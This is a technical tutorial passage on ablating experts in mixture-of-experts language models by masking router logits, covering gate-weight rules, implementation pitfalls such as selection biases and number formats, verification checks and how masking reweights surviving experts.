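# Causal Ablation by Router-Logit Masking in Mixture-of-Experts Models: Method, Assumptions and Pitfalls

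## How experts are selected and what an ablation is meant to show

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an ordinary "dense" model, all the parameters take part in every prediction. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called the router that selects a few of them for each token. This allows the model to have a great many parameters while using a modest amount of computation per token. Several families of openly downloadable models use this design, including Qwen3, DeepSeek and OLMoE.

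The division into experts also gives researchers convenient units to experiment on. If an expert matters for arithmetic, a model that cannot use it should get worse at arithmetic. Router masking is a common way to test this. The experimenter lowers the expert's score until the router can no longer select it, then measures how the model's behaviour changes. The meaning of the result depends on what happens inside the layer.

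### From token to experts

Inside the model, each token has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into next-token probabilities. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the one large feed-forward network of a dense model with N smaller networks in parallel, called experts.

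Write h for a token's vector as it enters this part of the layer. The router is usually a single matrix W with one row per expert, and it produces one score per expert:

z = W h

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, call these scores router logits. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, a rule known as top-k selection, and skips the rest. Call the selected set T. Each selected expert i computes an output vector y_i from h, the layer multiplies that output by a gate weight g_i, and the sum goes back into the residual stream:

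o = h + Σ g_i y_i, summing over the experts in T

*Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for the layer. The form leaves out the step in which models such as Qwen3 rescale h to a standard size before the router and the experts use it.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives typical sizes. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and selects 8 per token in every layer, so each token uses 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. OLMoE (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, *OLMoE*, 2024), which was released with its training data and code, selects 8 of 64 in each of 16 layers. Newer models have more experts and select a smaller share of them: *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists 10 of 512 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and DeepSeek (2026) gives 6 of 384 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Expert 5 in one layer and expert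 5 in the next are different networks that share only a number, so a claim about "expert 5" must specify the layer.

Both of those newer models also have a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router computes. The earlier DeepSeek-V3 adds its shared experts' outputs to the sum without a gate weight (DeepSeek, 2024). A shared expert has no router logit, so router masking cannot remove it. OLMoE and Qwen3 have no shared experts, which makes them simpler to study. In DeepSeek-V4's first three mixture-of-experts layers, a fixed function of the token's identity determines the experts, so there is no learned score to lower.

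### Three rules for the gate weights

Models differ in how they turn router logits into gate weights. Most start with a softmax, which converts the N logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), summing over all N experts

A renormalizing router divides each selected expert's probability by the total for the selected set, so that the gate weights sum to one. Qwen3 does this. A raw-probability router uses p_i as it stands, and since the unselected experts hold some of the probability, the selected weights sum to less than one. OLMoE does this. DeepSeek-V3 does without the softmax and passes each logit through a sigmoid by itself:

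s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_i))

It then divides by the sum of the selected scores. In a toy layer with four experts, logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, all three rules select the first two experts (ignoring a correction in DeepSeek-V3 described below) but weight them differently.

| Gate rule | Gate weight of a selected expert | Model | Weights in the toy layer | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, renormalized | g_i = p_i / (sum of p_j over T) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.73 and 0.27 | 1 |
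| Softmax, raw probabilities | g_i = p_i | OLMoE | 0.64 and 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Sigmoid, normalized | g_i = s_i / (sum of s_j over T) | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 |

The renormalized softmax equals a softmax over the selected logits alone, because the logits of unselected experts cancel out. Under the raw rule, those logits stay in the denominator, so every expert's logit affects every gate weight. The sum of the gate weights matters because it sets the size of the experts' joint contribution relative to h, and the later layers were trained with contributions of that size.

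The correction in DeepSeek-V3 is a bias b_i for each expert, adjusted during training to spread tokens evenly. The layer selects experts by s_i + b_i but computes gate weights from s_i alone, so the bias affects which experts take part but does not directly change how much each one contributes. DeepSeek-V4 keeps this arrangement but replaces the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus.

### Loss and perplexity

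The most common measure of damage is the loss. At each position, the loss in nats is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one eighth gives 2.08. Perplexity is e raised to the mean loss per token. Cheng and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.01 for the intact Qwen3-30B-A3B on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles. This corresponds to a mean loss of 2.08 nats, about the uncertainty of an even choice among eight tokens.

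Adding to the loss multiplies the perplexity. Whatever the starting point, an extra 0.1 nats raises perplexity by about 10.5 percent, and 1 nat multiplies it by about 2.7. The same result can therefore look more dramatic in perplexity than in nats when the perplexity is huge.

After Cheng and colleagues disabled half of OLMoE's experts, its perplexity rose from 10.89 to 798.58, but it still scored 59.6 percent on WinoGrande, a two-choice reasoning test on which guessing scores 50 percent. Perplexity depends on the probability of whole stretches of text, while a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model ranks highest, so neither is a test of a skill.

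### Observing an expert and intervening on it

An ablation is an experiment that disables one part of a system and compares the behaviour with and without it. For one expert e and some measure M, the result is the difference

Δ = M(model with e disabled) − M(intact model)

Getting this number requires an intervention. Much research on experts instead runs the unmodified model on some text and records which experts the router selects. Fayyaz and colleagues, for example, gave models the same questions with and without a document containing the answer. For each expert, they computed the fraction of question tokens routed to it in each condition, then subtracted the fraction without the document from the fraction with it. A large positive difference marks an expert that the router uses more when a document is present. It doesn't establish that the expert helps the model use the document, so they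 went on to change the routing and test whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

The router may select an expert that matters little to the result. It might select an expert on arithmetic problems because they contain digits, while other experts compute the correct answer. An expert's output might also duplicate what its neighbours supply. Gate weight is also only a rough guide to importance. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) broke the activity of three Qwen3-30B-A3B layers into interpretable features and found that the eight gate weights decline gradually from the highest-ranked expert to the lowest, while the contribution to any one feature comes mostly from a few experts.

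Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain the distinction using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers associations (does A go along with B?), the next covers interventions (does changing A change B?), and the highest covers counterfactuals about a single case (would B have happened here if A had been different?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above.

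In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether observational statistics identify the important experts in OLMoE and two other mixture-of-experts models. They computed four statistics for each expert over a body of text, including how often the router selects it and its mean gate weight when selected. At 200 token positions per layer, they ranked the experts active for that token by each statistic, then measured the change in loss from setting the highest-ranked expert's output to zero, and did the same for the lowest-ranked. If a statistic tracks importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should reliably do more harm. None of the four statistics met this test at any of the five layers in any of the three models. All 60 effects were below 0.23 standard deviations, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

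When Engmann and colleagues ranked experts by their gate weight on the token under test, only one effect was statistically significant, in OLMoE's last layer (0.231 standard deviations, p = 0.0013). Even the most direct observational measure therefore predicted the outcome weakly, and only in that layer. The margins of error were about ±0.14, so the test could have missed small real effects. It also did not cover contrasts between two kinds of text, such as the one Fayyaz and colleagues used.

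Part of the explanation may be that there was often little effect to predict. In the early and middle OLMoE layers that Engmann and colleagues tested, zeroing seven of the eight active experts raised the mean loss by less than 0.083 nats, compared with 0.431 nats in the last layer. An early-layer expert can be used often and have a sizeable gate weight, yet the model can still predict the next token almost as well without it.

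### The inference and its assumptions

Router masking is meant to support this inference: if behaviour B fails when expert e is unavailable, then e was needed for B.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) give a typical example in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*. They asked models factual questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router weighted more heavily in the languages where the model answered correctly. They then disabled all the experts found for a question, at most 25 at once, and asked again. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 35.5 percent of its previously correct answers, with an average of about 17 of its 6,144 experts disabled. GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model with a sigmoid router, lost 48.0 percent. With random sets of the same size disabled, the two models lost 4.4 and 5.0 percent. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that their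 method often finds experts essential for answering the specific question.

That conclusion is a good deal stronger than "disabling these experts changed the answers". To get from one to the other takes four assumptions.

1. Only e's contribution changes. In the layer where e sits, the output should differ from the intact output by exactly g_e y_e, with the other selected experts computing the same vectors and keeping the same gate weights.
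2. Nothing takes e's place. The comparison is supposed to be between having e and lacking it. If some other component fills the gap, the experiment compares e with that component.
3. The rest of the model works as before. Later layers, and the processing of later tokens, should run through the same parts in the same way, so that any failure of B comes from the missing contribution and not from a disturbance elsewhere.
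4. The measure tracks B. The score should drop when the model loses B, and should not drop for unrelated reasons such as a general decline in fluency.

Each of these assumptions can fail. The second fails almost by design, because a masked router still selects k experts and so brings in a replacement. The measured change in behaviour is still a real effect of the intervention, but it is uncertain whether the change can be attributed to e. Even if all four assumptions held, the finding would cover only the prompts in the experiment. Using a model's refusals as an example, Joshi and colleagues say that an intervention can show that editing a component changes refusal under the tested conditions, but does not identify the component as the refusal mechanism.

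### Where the minus infinity comes from

In formulas, and often in code, router masking consists of writing minus infinity (or a very large negative number) in place of the expert's score. The convention goes back to the sparsely gated layer of Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, where it had nothing to do with ablation. Their router computes a score for every expert and adds some random noise, which helps to spread tokens across experts. A function called KeepTopK then leaves the k highest scores alone and sets all the others to minus infinity. A softmax follows, and since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, every expert outside the top k gets a gate weight of exactly zero. The purpose was to save computation: where the gate weight is zero, nobody needs to run the expert, and a layer can have thousands of experts while evaluating a handful.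 (A softmax over the remaining scores is also the renormalized rule, so this 2017 layer weights its experts the way Qwen3 does.)

In that use, Shazeer and colleagues write minus infinity after the ranking, for experts that were not selected, so the selection stays the same. An ablation writes it before the ranking, for an expert that might have been selected, and so can change the selection. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes an ablation that replaces the router's similarity score for an expert with minus infinity. Blocking one expert associated with expressions of time lowered the probability under study by 33.7 percent on relevant prompts. Blocking an expert associated with cardinal numbers had no measurable effect, because the router had rarely selected that expert on the test prompts.

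## How the mask is applied in practice

Router masking adds one line to the computation of a layer. Everything else in this sketch belongs to the model's ordinary operation:

```
for each mixture-of-experts layer L:
    for each token vector h:
        z = W h                            # router logits
        for e in masked[L]: z[e] = -inf    # the added line
        T = the k experts with the highest z
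        g = gate weights for T, by the model's own rule
        o = h + sum of g[i] * y[i] over i in T
```

The experimenter fixes the lists `masked[L]` before the run. Masking doesn't change the model's parameters, so removing the masking line restores the original model. Published experiments differ in where they apply this line and what number they write to the masked logits. Some routing code processes that number in a way that partly defeats the mask.

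### Layers, tokens and phases

A mask is a set of layer-and-expert pairs. Bandarkar and colleagues excluded the first six and last six layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where routing depends heavily on the language of the text. They masked about 17 experts on average across the remaining 36 layers, or roughly one for every two layers.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, masked far more of the model. They studied Cohere's Command A+, which selects 8 of 128 experts per layer, and grouped its experts into families of 16, such as Arabic and mathematics. To disable a family, they set its experts' logits to minus infinity at every mixture-of-experts layer. They identify experts by number alone (the Spanish and Arabic families, for example, share experts 30 and 86), so a family of 16 appears to mean 16 different networks in each of 32 layers, or 512 in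 all. The number of masked experts can be compared between papers only if it was counted the same way in both.

Unless the code restricts it, the mask applies to every token, including the special markers that a chat format puts around the user's text. It can also be much narrower. Engmann and colleagues, who zeroed expert outputs instead of masking router logits, intervened at one layer and one token position at a time and measured the loss at that same position. Their measurement therefore excludes any effect that travels through other tokens.

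A model answers a prompt in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt, storing key and value vectors for each token that attention will use later, and then generates the answer one token at a time. If the mask is on only during generation, the intact model computes the prompt's stored vectors, so any damage arises while the model writes the answer. Masking only the reading phase instead shows the damage from how the model processed the prompt. Masking both phases gives the total damage without separating these two sources. Measuring the likelihood of a fixed text involves no generation phase, because the model reads the prompt and the reference answer together.

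### What to write in place of the logit

The simplest way to mask an expert is to set its router logit to minus infinity, since no unmasked expert can rank lower. Some implementations use a large negative constant such as −10⁶ instead, which normally has the same effect.

Bandarkar and colleagues describe a milder version. For each token, they replace the target expert's logit with the lowest logit of any expert in that layer, so the target ties for the lowest.

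Fayyaz and colleagues call their method SteerMoE, and it can promote experts as well as suppress them. It first converts the logits into log-softmax scores, the logarithms of the softmax probabilities:

s = log softmax(z)

To suppress an expert, the method sets its score to s_min − ε, and to promote one, it sets the score to s_max + ε, where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores for that token and ε is a small margin such as 0.01. The model then applies its usual softmax and top-k selection to the edited scores. In a test with documents that contradict one another, suppressing some experts and promoting others raised the share of Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers that were faithful to the documents from 28 to 45 percent.

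The log-softmax step makes no difference for a softmax router. It subtracts the same number, ln Σ exp(z_j), from every logit, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Writing z_min − ε into the raw logits would therefore produce the same probabilities. The stated reason for the step is that logits have different ranges in different models and layers, and a shared scale lets one value of ε have a consistent effect, but with a softmax router ε has the same effect without the step.

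A better argument for the small margin applies to promotion. A promoted expert with an enormous score would take nearly all the gate weight from the other selected experts. With a margin of 0.01, it gets only about 1 percent more weight than the expert that previously ranked first. Suppression doesn't carry this risk as long as enough unmasked experts remain.

If the router renormalizes and at least k unmasked experts score clearly higher than the masked one, all these versions give the same output, because the logits of unselected experts cancel out of the gate weights. By Bandarkar and colleagues' own formula for the gate weights, writing −10⁶ would not flatten the differences between the selected experts' weights, although they prefer the lowest logit on the grounds that it would. With a raw-probability router, the number written affects the weights slightly, because the masked expert's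 exponential stays in the denominator.

### When too few experts remain

Top-k selection always returns k experts, even if the mask leaves fewer than k to choose from. For example, in a toy layer with a renormalizing router, four experts with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, masking the first three experts leaves only one unmasked, so top-k also selects a masked expert.

| Number written | Logits after the overwrite | Experts selected | Gate weights |
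| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minus infinity | −∞, −∞, −∞, −1 | expert 4 and a masked expert | 1 and 0 |
| Lowest logit | −1, −1, −1, −1 | any two | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Lowest logit minus 0.01 | −1.01, −1.01, −1.01, −1 | expert 4 and a masked expert | 0.502 and 0.498 |

Minus infinity works as intended because the masked expert takes up a slot but gets zero weight. The constant −10⁶ gives the same result here because its exponential underflows to zero. The milder versions let a masked expert supply about half of the output. With the lowest-logit rule, both selected experts may be masked.

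Even with exactly k unmasked experts, a masked expert can be selected if one of the unmasked experts has the lowest logit, because that expert then ties with the masked ones for the last slot. The SteerMoE margin breaks the tie, but only if the number format is precise enough to represent it. In bfloat16, a compact format common in language models, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 in magnitude are about 0.03 apart. The lowest log-softmax score among 64 experts is never above −4.16 (the logarithm of 1/64), so subtracting 0.01 from it in bfloat16 changes nothing. Both the subtraction and the comparison that follows need 32-bit arithmetic.

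None of this arises in most experiments on models with many experts. Cheng and colleagues disabled half of the experts in every layer, and even their smallest model, with 32 experts per layer, had 16 experts left for 8 slots. It does arise in a model such as Mixtral-8x7B, which selects 2 of 8 experts, when seven experts in one layer are masked and only one is left for the two slots.

If the mask covers every expert in a layer, setting their logits to minus infinity makes the softmax undefined and produces NaN ("not a number") values, which spread through the residual stream to every later layer. This failure is easy to notice. Setting the logits to −10⁶ instead makes them all equal, so the layer runs k arbitrary experts with equal weights, and the experiment still ends with a plausible score. To disable all the experts in a layer, an experimenter should explicitly skip the sum over experts.

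Sigmoid routers can have a similar problem, and the outcome depends on the software. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, the routing code for DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 divides the selected scores by their sum, so it divides zero by zero if every selected expert has a score of zero. A DeepSeek-V3 port in EasyDeL, a community library, adds 10⁻²⁰ to the sum before dividing, so the routed experts contribute zero and the run continues.

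Number formats can also cause problems. The largest finite number in the 16-bit format fp16 is 65,504, so −10⁶ becomes minus infinity in that format. Code that builds a mask by multiplying a vector of zeros and ones by minus infinity fails for every unmasked expert, because zero times infinity is undefined. vLLM uses the lowest finite number in a similar multiplication. Severe ablations can also push other quantities out of range. When an fp16 perplexity computation overflowed, Cheng and colleagues repeated it in 32-bit arithmetic, but they left the task accuracies for those configurations in fp16.

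### Overwriting at the wrong step

Code that edits the target's score at a different step usually runs without an error but performs a different experiment. The table follows from the gate rules for softmax routers. An edit after the softmax sets the target's probability to zero.

| Point of the edit | Renormalizing router | Raw-probability router |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the softmax | Router masking | Router masking |
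| After the softmax, before selection | Same result as router masking | A replacement enters, but the gate weights come from the unmasked softmax (keep-scale rerouting) |
| After selection, before the final gate weights | No replacement; the other experts' weights grow to sum to one (survivor renormalization) | No replacement; the other experts keep their weights (expert zeroing) |
| Logit edited after the final gate weights | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

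Cheng and colleagues ran several of these operations as separate conditions. For ordinary removal, they masked the experts before the softmax. For keep-scale rerouting, they excluded the experts only at selection and kept the original denominator. In routers that normally renormalize, this meant skipping the renormalization step.

It is easy to apply the mask too late by accident. In vLLM, the *cpu fused moe* function, which runs the expert layer on CPUs, takes the router logits together with k and the normalization setting, so expert selection happens inside the call. The logits have to be overwritten before the call, because editing them after the function returns has no effect.

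### Routers that add a bias for selection only

The load-balancing bias in DeepSeek-V3 can make a mask fail, because the bias is part of the selection score s_i + b_i but not the gate weight. vLLM's code matches the DeepSeek-V3 report on this point. NVIDIA's *Moe Sigmoid Group Topk Kernels* gives the same rule for the Nemotron-H models, and Oakland University's *Mixture of Experts (GLM-5)* gives it for GLM-5.

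Now set z_e to minus infinity for some expert e. Its sigmoid score becomes zero, but its selection score becomes b_e, which is an ordinary number. Expert e still ranks above an unmasked expert j whenever

b_e > s_j + b_j, or equivalently b_e − b_j > s_j

If fewer than k unmasked experts rank above the masked expert e, e still takes one of the k slots. Its gate weight is zero, so it contributes nothing, but no other expert replaces it, and the mask amounts to expert zeroing. In DeepSeek-V3, which divides by the sum of the selected scores, the other k − 1 experts also share the whole weight, so the operation is survivor renormalization.

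For example, suppose four experts have sigmoid scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only the first has a bias, of 0.4, and k = 2. The intact layer selects experts 1 and 2. With expert 1 masked, the selection scores are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the layer still selects experts 1 and 2, and expert 2 gets a gate weight of 1. A working mask would have replaced expert 1 with expert 3, which would have a weight of 0.375.

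This result is derived from the published rule and code, not measured. How often it happens in a trained model depends on how large the bias differences are relative to the scores of the likely replacements. Training raises the bias of experts that receive too few tokens, so rarely used experts are the most likely to keep a slot when masked. The derivation also applies to DeepSeek-V4, because its scoring function, the square root of the softplus, is zero at minus infinity too.

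With the lowest-logit rule, the masked expert's sigmoid score is small but positive, so the expert still contributes a little if it is still selected. Bandarkar and colleagues used this rule on GLM-4.5-Air, which has a sigmoid router. If GLM-4.5-Air also has a selection bias, as GLM-5 does, some of their masked experts may have stayed partly active.

Some software departs from the standard rule. The EasyDeL port appears to take the gate weights from the biased selection scores, and an NVIDIA router component has a setting, `router_weight_uses_score_correction_bias`, whose name suggests the same behaviour. In either case, the weight of a masked expert that kept its slot would depend on its bias.

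The remedy is to overwrite the selection score after the code has added the bias, or to give the target both a very low logit and a very low bias. Lowering only the bias is less safe because the gate weight comes from the unbiased score. If the target were still selected because there were too few other candidates, it would contribute at full strength.

DeepSeek-V3 has another selection step that a mask can disturb. As MoE Competition's *DeepSeek MoE Routing Algorithm* describes, the router divides its 256 experts into 8 groups, keeps the 4 best groups for each token, and chooses 8 experts from those. vLLM scores a group by adding its two highest selection scores. Masking a high-scoring expert therefore lowers its group's score and can push the group out of the top 4, which makes its other 31 experts unavailable for that token. To remove only one expert, an experimenter can apply the mask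 after the router chooses the groups.

### Checks to run first

Most of these faults produce a believable score, so it is worth testing the mask before measuring anything with it.

The most direct test is to count how often the router selects the target experts before and after masking them. When Salomone and colleagues did this, the count fell from thousands to zero. Both counts are necessary because an expert that the router never selects on the test text gives zero even without the mask. The selection-bias problem and most mistakes in the order of steps produce a nonzero count after masking. If a layer has fewer than k unmasked experts, the router must select some masked ones, so the test is instead whether their total gate weight is zero.

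Running the model with an empty mask should reproduce the intact model, and Cheng and colleagues included this check. It catches code that changes the routing even when no experts are masked. Feeding log-softmax scores into a sigmoid router would cause this error, because a sigmoid depends on each logit's value and not only on the differences between logits. The comparison should use losses or next-token probabilities, because sampled answers are too noisy. Bandarkar and colleagues estimate that small prompt changes or random generation alone shift their results by 1 to 2 percent. Engmann and colleagues compared the loss from their own code with the reference loss from the Hugging Face library and accepted a difference of up to 0.01 in half precision, or 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic.

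Many experiments install the intervention as a hook, a function that the program attaches to a layer and runs whenever the layer runs. If a hook isn't removed after one condition, it also alters the next. To rule this out, Engmann and colleagues measured the loss at one position before the ablation, during it and after clearing the hook, and required the first and last values to agree within 0.001. They also checked that the losses at 100 positions in a text were mostly distinct, to catch code that reads the same position every time.

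Their remaining test checked whether ablating an expert changes the loss more at positions where the router had selected it than at positions where it had not. Router masking allows a stricter test. If the router renormalizes the weights of the selected experts and does not use expert groups, masking an unselected expert at a single layer and token should change nothing.

Fast software often replaces several steps of the layer with a fused kernel, a single program on the graphics processor that does the work of all of them. An edit to the plain version of the code may then never run. In vLLM, the grouped selection function can call a fused version in its first lines, depending on the settings and the hardware. The plain version also chooses groups one way for up to 1,024 tokens and another way for more, so a short test prompt exercises only one of the two. Cheng and colleagues compared the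 plain and fused versions on every path they measured.

To save time, a server may use prefix caching, which stores the keys and values for a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. If the intact model runs first, the masked run can reuse keys and values computed without the mask, so the mask affects only the tokens that the server still has to process. Running the masked model first can contaminate the intact run in the same way. The experimenter should switch the cache off or clear it between conditions.

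To record router logits, Bandarkar and colleagues turned off prefix caching and batching (processing several requests at once), which made the run much slower. Batching can also cause masking errors when each question has its own mask, because the code must apply the right mask to each token in the batch.

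## What changes inside the masked layer

When the mask works, the router can no longer select expert e, and another expert r takes its slot. The layer's output then changes for three reasons, which a short calculation can separate.

### Three parts of one change

Take a single token at the first layer where the mask applies. Its vector h is still the same as in the intact model, and each expert computes its output from h alone, so every y_i is also the same in both runs. Only the selected set and the gate weights differ. Write g_i for a gate weight in the intact layer, g'_i for the weight under the mask, and S for the surviving experts, which the router selects in both runs:

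intact: o = h + g_e y_e + Σ g_i y_i, summing over S

masked: o' = h + g'_r y_r + Σ g'_i y_i, summing over S

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the exact change:

o' − o = − g_e y_e + g'_r y_r + Σ (g'_i − g_i) y_i, summing over S

The first term is the lost contribution, the second is the replacement, and the third is the reweighting of the surviving experts. The experimenter set out to study only the lost contribution. The vector h cancels, and so does the output of any shared expert, because that expert processes the same h with the same weight in both runs. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), which uses the SteerMoE edit to switch experts on and off, also notes that shared experts remain unchanged.

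If the mask removes several of the token's selected experts, the first term becomes a sum over those experts and the second a sum over equally many replacements. The identity in this form comes from research on pruning, which deletes experts permanently to save memory. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich et al., 2025) derived a version for one deleted expert, and *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul et al., 2026) extended it to any number. Both papers combine the lost contribution and the replacement into a single "substitution error" and call the rest "renormalization error". That suits pruning, where the replacement is permanent and only the total error matters. An ablation is meant to provide information about e, so the replacement has to be kept separate.

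An experimenter can compute all three terms by saving h and running the k selected experts plus r on it. The split applies only to the layer's output vector. Because later layers are nonlinear, the experimenter can't divide a 10-point drop in accuracy among the three terms.

### Five experts, two slots

Suppose a layer has five experts with router logits 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, and k = 2. The softmax probabilities are 0.563, 0.207, 0.126, 0.076 and 0.028. The intact layer selects experts 1 and 2. With expert 1 masked, it selects experts 2 and 3, so expert 2 is the survivor and expert 3 is the replacement. The gate weights depend on the rule the model uses to compute them. The sigmoid row assumes no selection bias.

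| Router | Expert 1, lost | Expert 3, entering | Expert 2, before and after | Sum of weights, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, renormalized | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.269 → 0.622 | 1 → 1 |
| Softmax, raw probabilities | 0.563 | 0.287 | 0.207 → 0.474 | 0.770 → 0.761 |
| Sigmoid, normalized | 0.546 | 0.460 | 0.454 → 0.540 | 1 → 1 |

Under either softmax rule, expert 2 ends up with more than twice its former weight, although the experimenter did nothing to it. For the renormalizing router, the change in the output is

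o' − o = − 0.731 y_1 + 0.378 y_3 + 0.354 y_2

The two unwanted terms have a total weight of 0.731 (the last two figures are rounded), exactly the weight that expert 1 lost. Every renormalizing router moves all the weight taken from e to the replacement and the surviving experts, because the weights sum to one before and after the mask.

If the three output vectors have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, the lost contribution accounts for about two thirds of the squared length of the change, and the side effects account for the other third. If all three experts instead compute the same vector, the change is zero, no matter how much expert 1 was contributing.

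### The inflation factor

In the raw-probability router, expert 2's weight rises because the mask shrinks the denominator of the softmax. Let D be the set of masked experts in the layer and P their total probability for this token before masking. Setting their logits to minus infinity removes their exponentials from the denominator, leaving a fraction 1 − P of the original sum. Every unmasked expert's probability therefore becomes

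q_i = p_i / (1 − P)

Cheng and colleagues derive this formula, as do Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, which compares ways to fill a deleted expert's slot. In the example, P is 0.563, so the factor 1/(1 − P) is 2.29. This raises expert 2 from 0.207 to 0.474 and expert 3 from 0.126 to 0.287. The factor is 1.05 when P is 0.05, 2 when P is 0.5, and 10 when P is 0.9.

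For a raw-probability router, inflation accounts for the entire reweighting term. If the layer had kept the original denominator, expert 2's weight would have stayed at 0.207. Inflation also increases the replacement's weight, which can exceed the weight e had if the two experts' probabilities were nearly equal. Masking can raise or lower the sum of the weights. The sum fell slightly in the five-expert example, but in a four-expert example from Ali and colleagues, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, masking the first expert raises it from 0.70 to 0.83.

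A renormalizing router divides each q_i by the total of the selected q's. Since every q contains the same factor, it cancels:

g'_i = [p_i / (1 − P)] / [Σ p_j / (1 − P)] = p_i / Σ p_j, summing over the newly selected set

The survivors still gain weight, but for a different reason. The replacement has a lower probability than the expert it replaced, so the survivors' probabilities are divided by a smaller total. For one masked expert, each survivor's weight is multiplied by (1 − g'_r) / (1 − g_e). In the example, this factor is 0.622 / 0.269, or 2.31.

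Each sigmoid score depends only on its own logit, so overwriting one logit leaves the other scores unchanged and there is no inflation to cancel. The weights change only through division by the sum of the selected scores. In the example this effect is small because the sigmoid scores of experts 1 and 3 are fairly close, at 0.881 and 0.622, whereas their softmax probabilities differ by a factor of 4.5.

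A selection bias can make the surviving experts lose weight instead of gaining it. Moonlight-16B-A3B, one of the models compared by Ali and colleagues, has a sigmoid router with a selection bias like DeepSeek-V3's. Because the bias affects which experts are selected, a replacement expert may have a higher score than the one it replaces, which reduces the survivors' weights. With a quarter of Moonlight's experts removed, the selected scores had a higher total than in the intact model for 9.9 percent of token-layer pairs.

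### Tokens that never selected the expert

Inflation also affects tokens that the router would not have sent to the masked expert anyway. If we mask expert 4 in the example instead of expert 1, the router still selects experts 1 and 2. In a renormalizing router, their weights remain 0.731 and 0.269, so there is no inflation and the layer's output is identical.

In a raw-probability router, P is now 0.076, so the weights rise from 0.563 and 0.207 to 0.609 and 0.224. The direction of the experts' joint contribution stays the same, but it is 8 percent larger:

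o' − o = [P / (1 − P)] Σ g_i y_i, summing over the selected set

Lasby and colleagues write that pruning causes errors only when the pruned expert is among a token's top k. This is correct for normalized gate weights, which they assume, but not for OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In those models, a mask can change the score on a text even if no token selected the target, and the whole effect then comes from rescaling. This effect is small when the mask covers one expert with a small probability, but large when it covers half the experts, because a randomly chosen half holds half the probability on average, and P = 0.5 doubles the gate weight of every expert that stays selected.

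### Does a very negative logit flatten the weights?

Bandarkar and colleagues avoid values such as −10⁶ in Qwen3-30B-A3B because they expect them to flatten the selected experts' weights. They argue in an appendix that unselected experts' logits influence the softmax, and therefore even the renormalized weights. They use the lowest logit instead, as *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did. They say this also disturbs the weights' natural ratios, but more subtly, whereas the sigmoid router of GLM-4.5-Air leaves those ratios intact.

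The ratio of two softmax probabilities settles the matter. Both have the same denominator, so it drops out:

p_i / p_j = exp(z_i) / exp(z_j) = exp(z_i − z_j)

The value assigned to the masked expert's logit doesn't affect the ratio between the other experts' weights. In the example, experts 2 and 3 keep a ratio of exp(0.5), or about 1.65. Renormalizing preserves this ratio because it divides both weights by the same total.

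| Number written for expert 1 | Raw weights of experts 2 and 3 | Ratio | Renormalized weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minus infinity, or −10⁶ | 0.474 and 0.287 | 1.65 | 0.622 and 0.378 |
| Lowest logit minus 0.01 | 0.446 and 0.270 | 1.65 | 0.622 and 0.378 |
| Lowest logit (−1) | 0.445 and 0.270 | 1.65 | 0.622 and 0.378 |

So the statement is wrong in exact arithmetic. The lowest-logit rule doesn't change the ratios either, and softmax and sigmoid routers behave alike in this respect. In some models, this follows directly from the order of operations. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes OpenAI's implementation of gpt-oss-20b, which first picks the top k logits and then applies the softmax to those alone, so a masked logit that isn't selected isn't used to calculate the weights.

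Masking can also make the selected weights look flatter because it changes which experts are selected. In the example, the intact layer has weights of 0.731 and 0.269, while the masked layer has more even weights of 0.622 and 0.378 because masking removes the strongest expert. This effect is the same for all three numbers in the table. Masking expert 2 instead makes the weights less even, with 0.818 for expert 1 and 0.182 for expert 3.

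The mistake probably did not affect the Qwen3 results, because the choice of floor makes no difference when the router renormalizes and enough experts remain unmasked.

### What the floor changes in a raw-probability router

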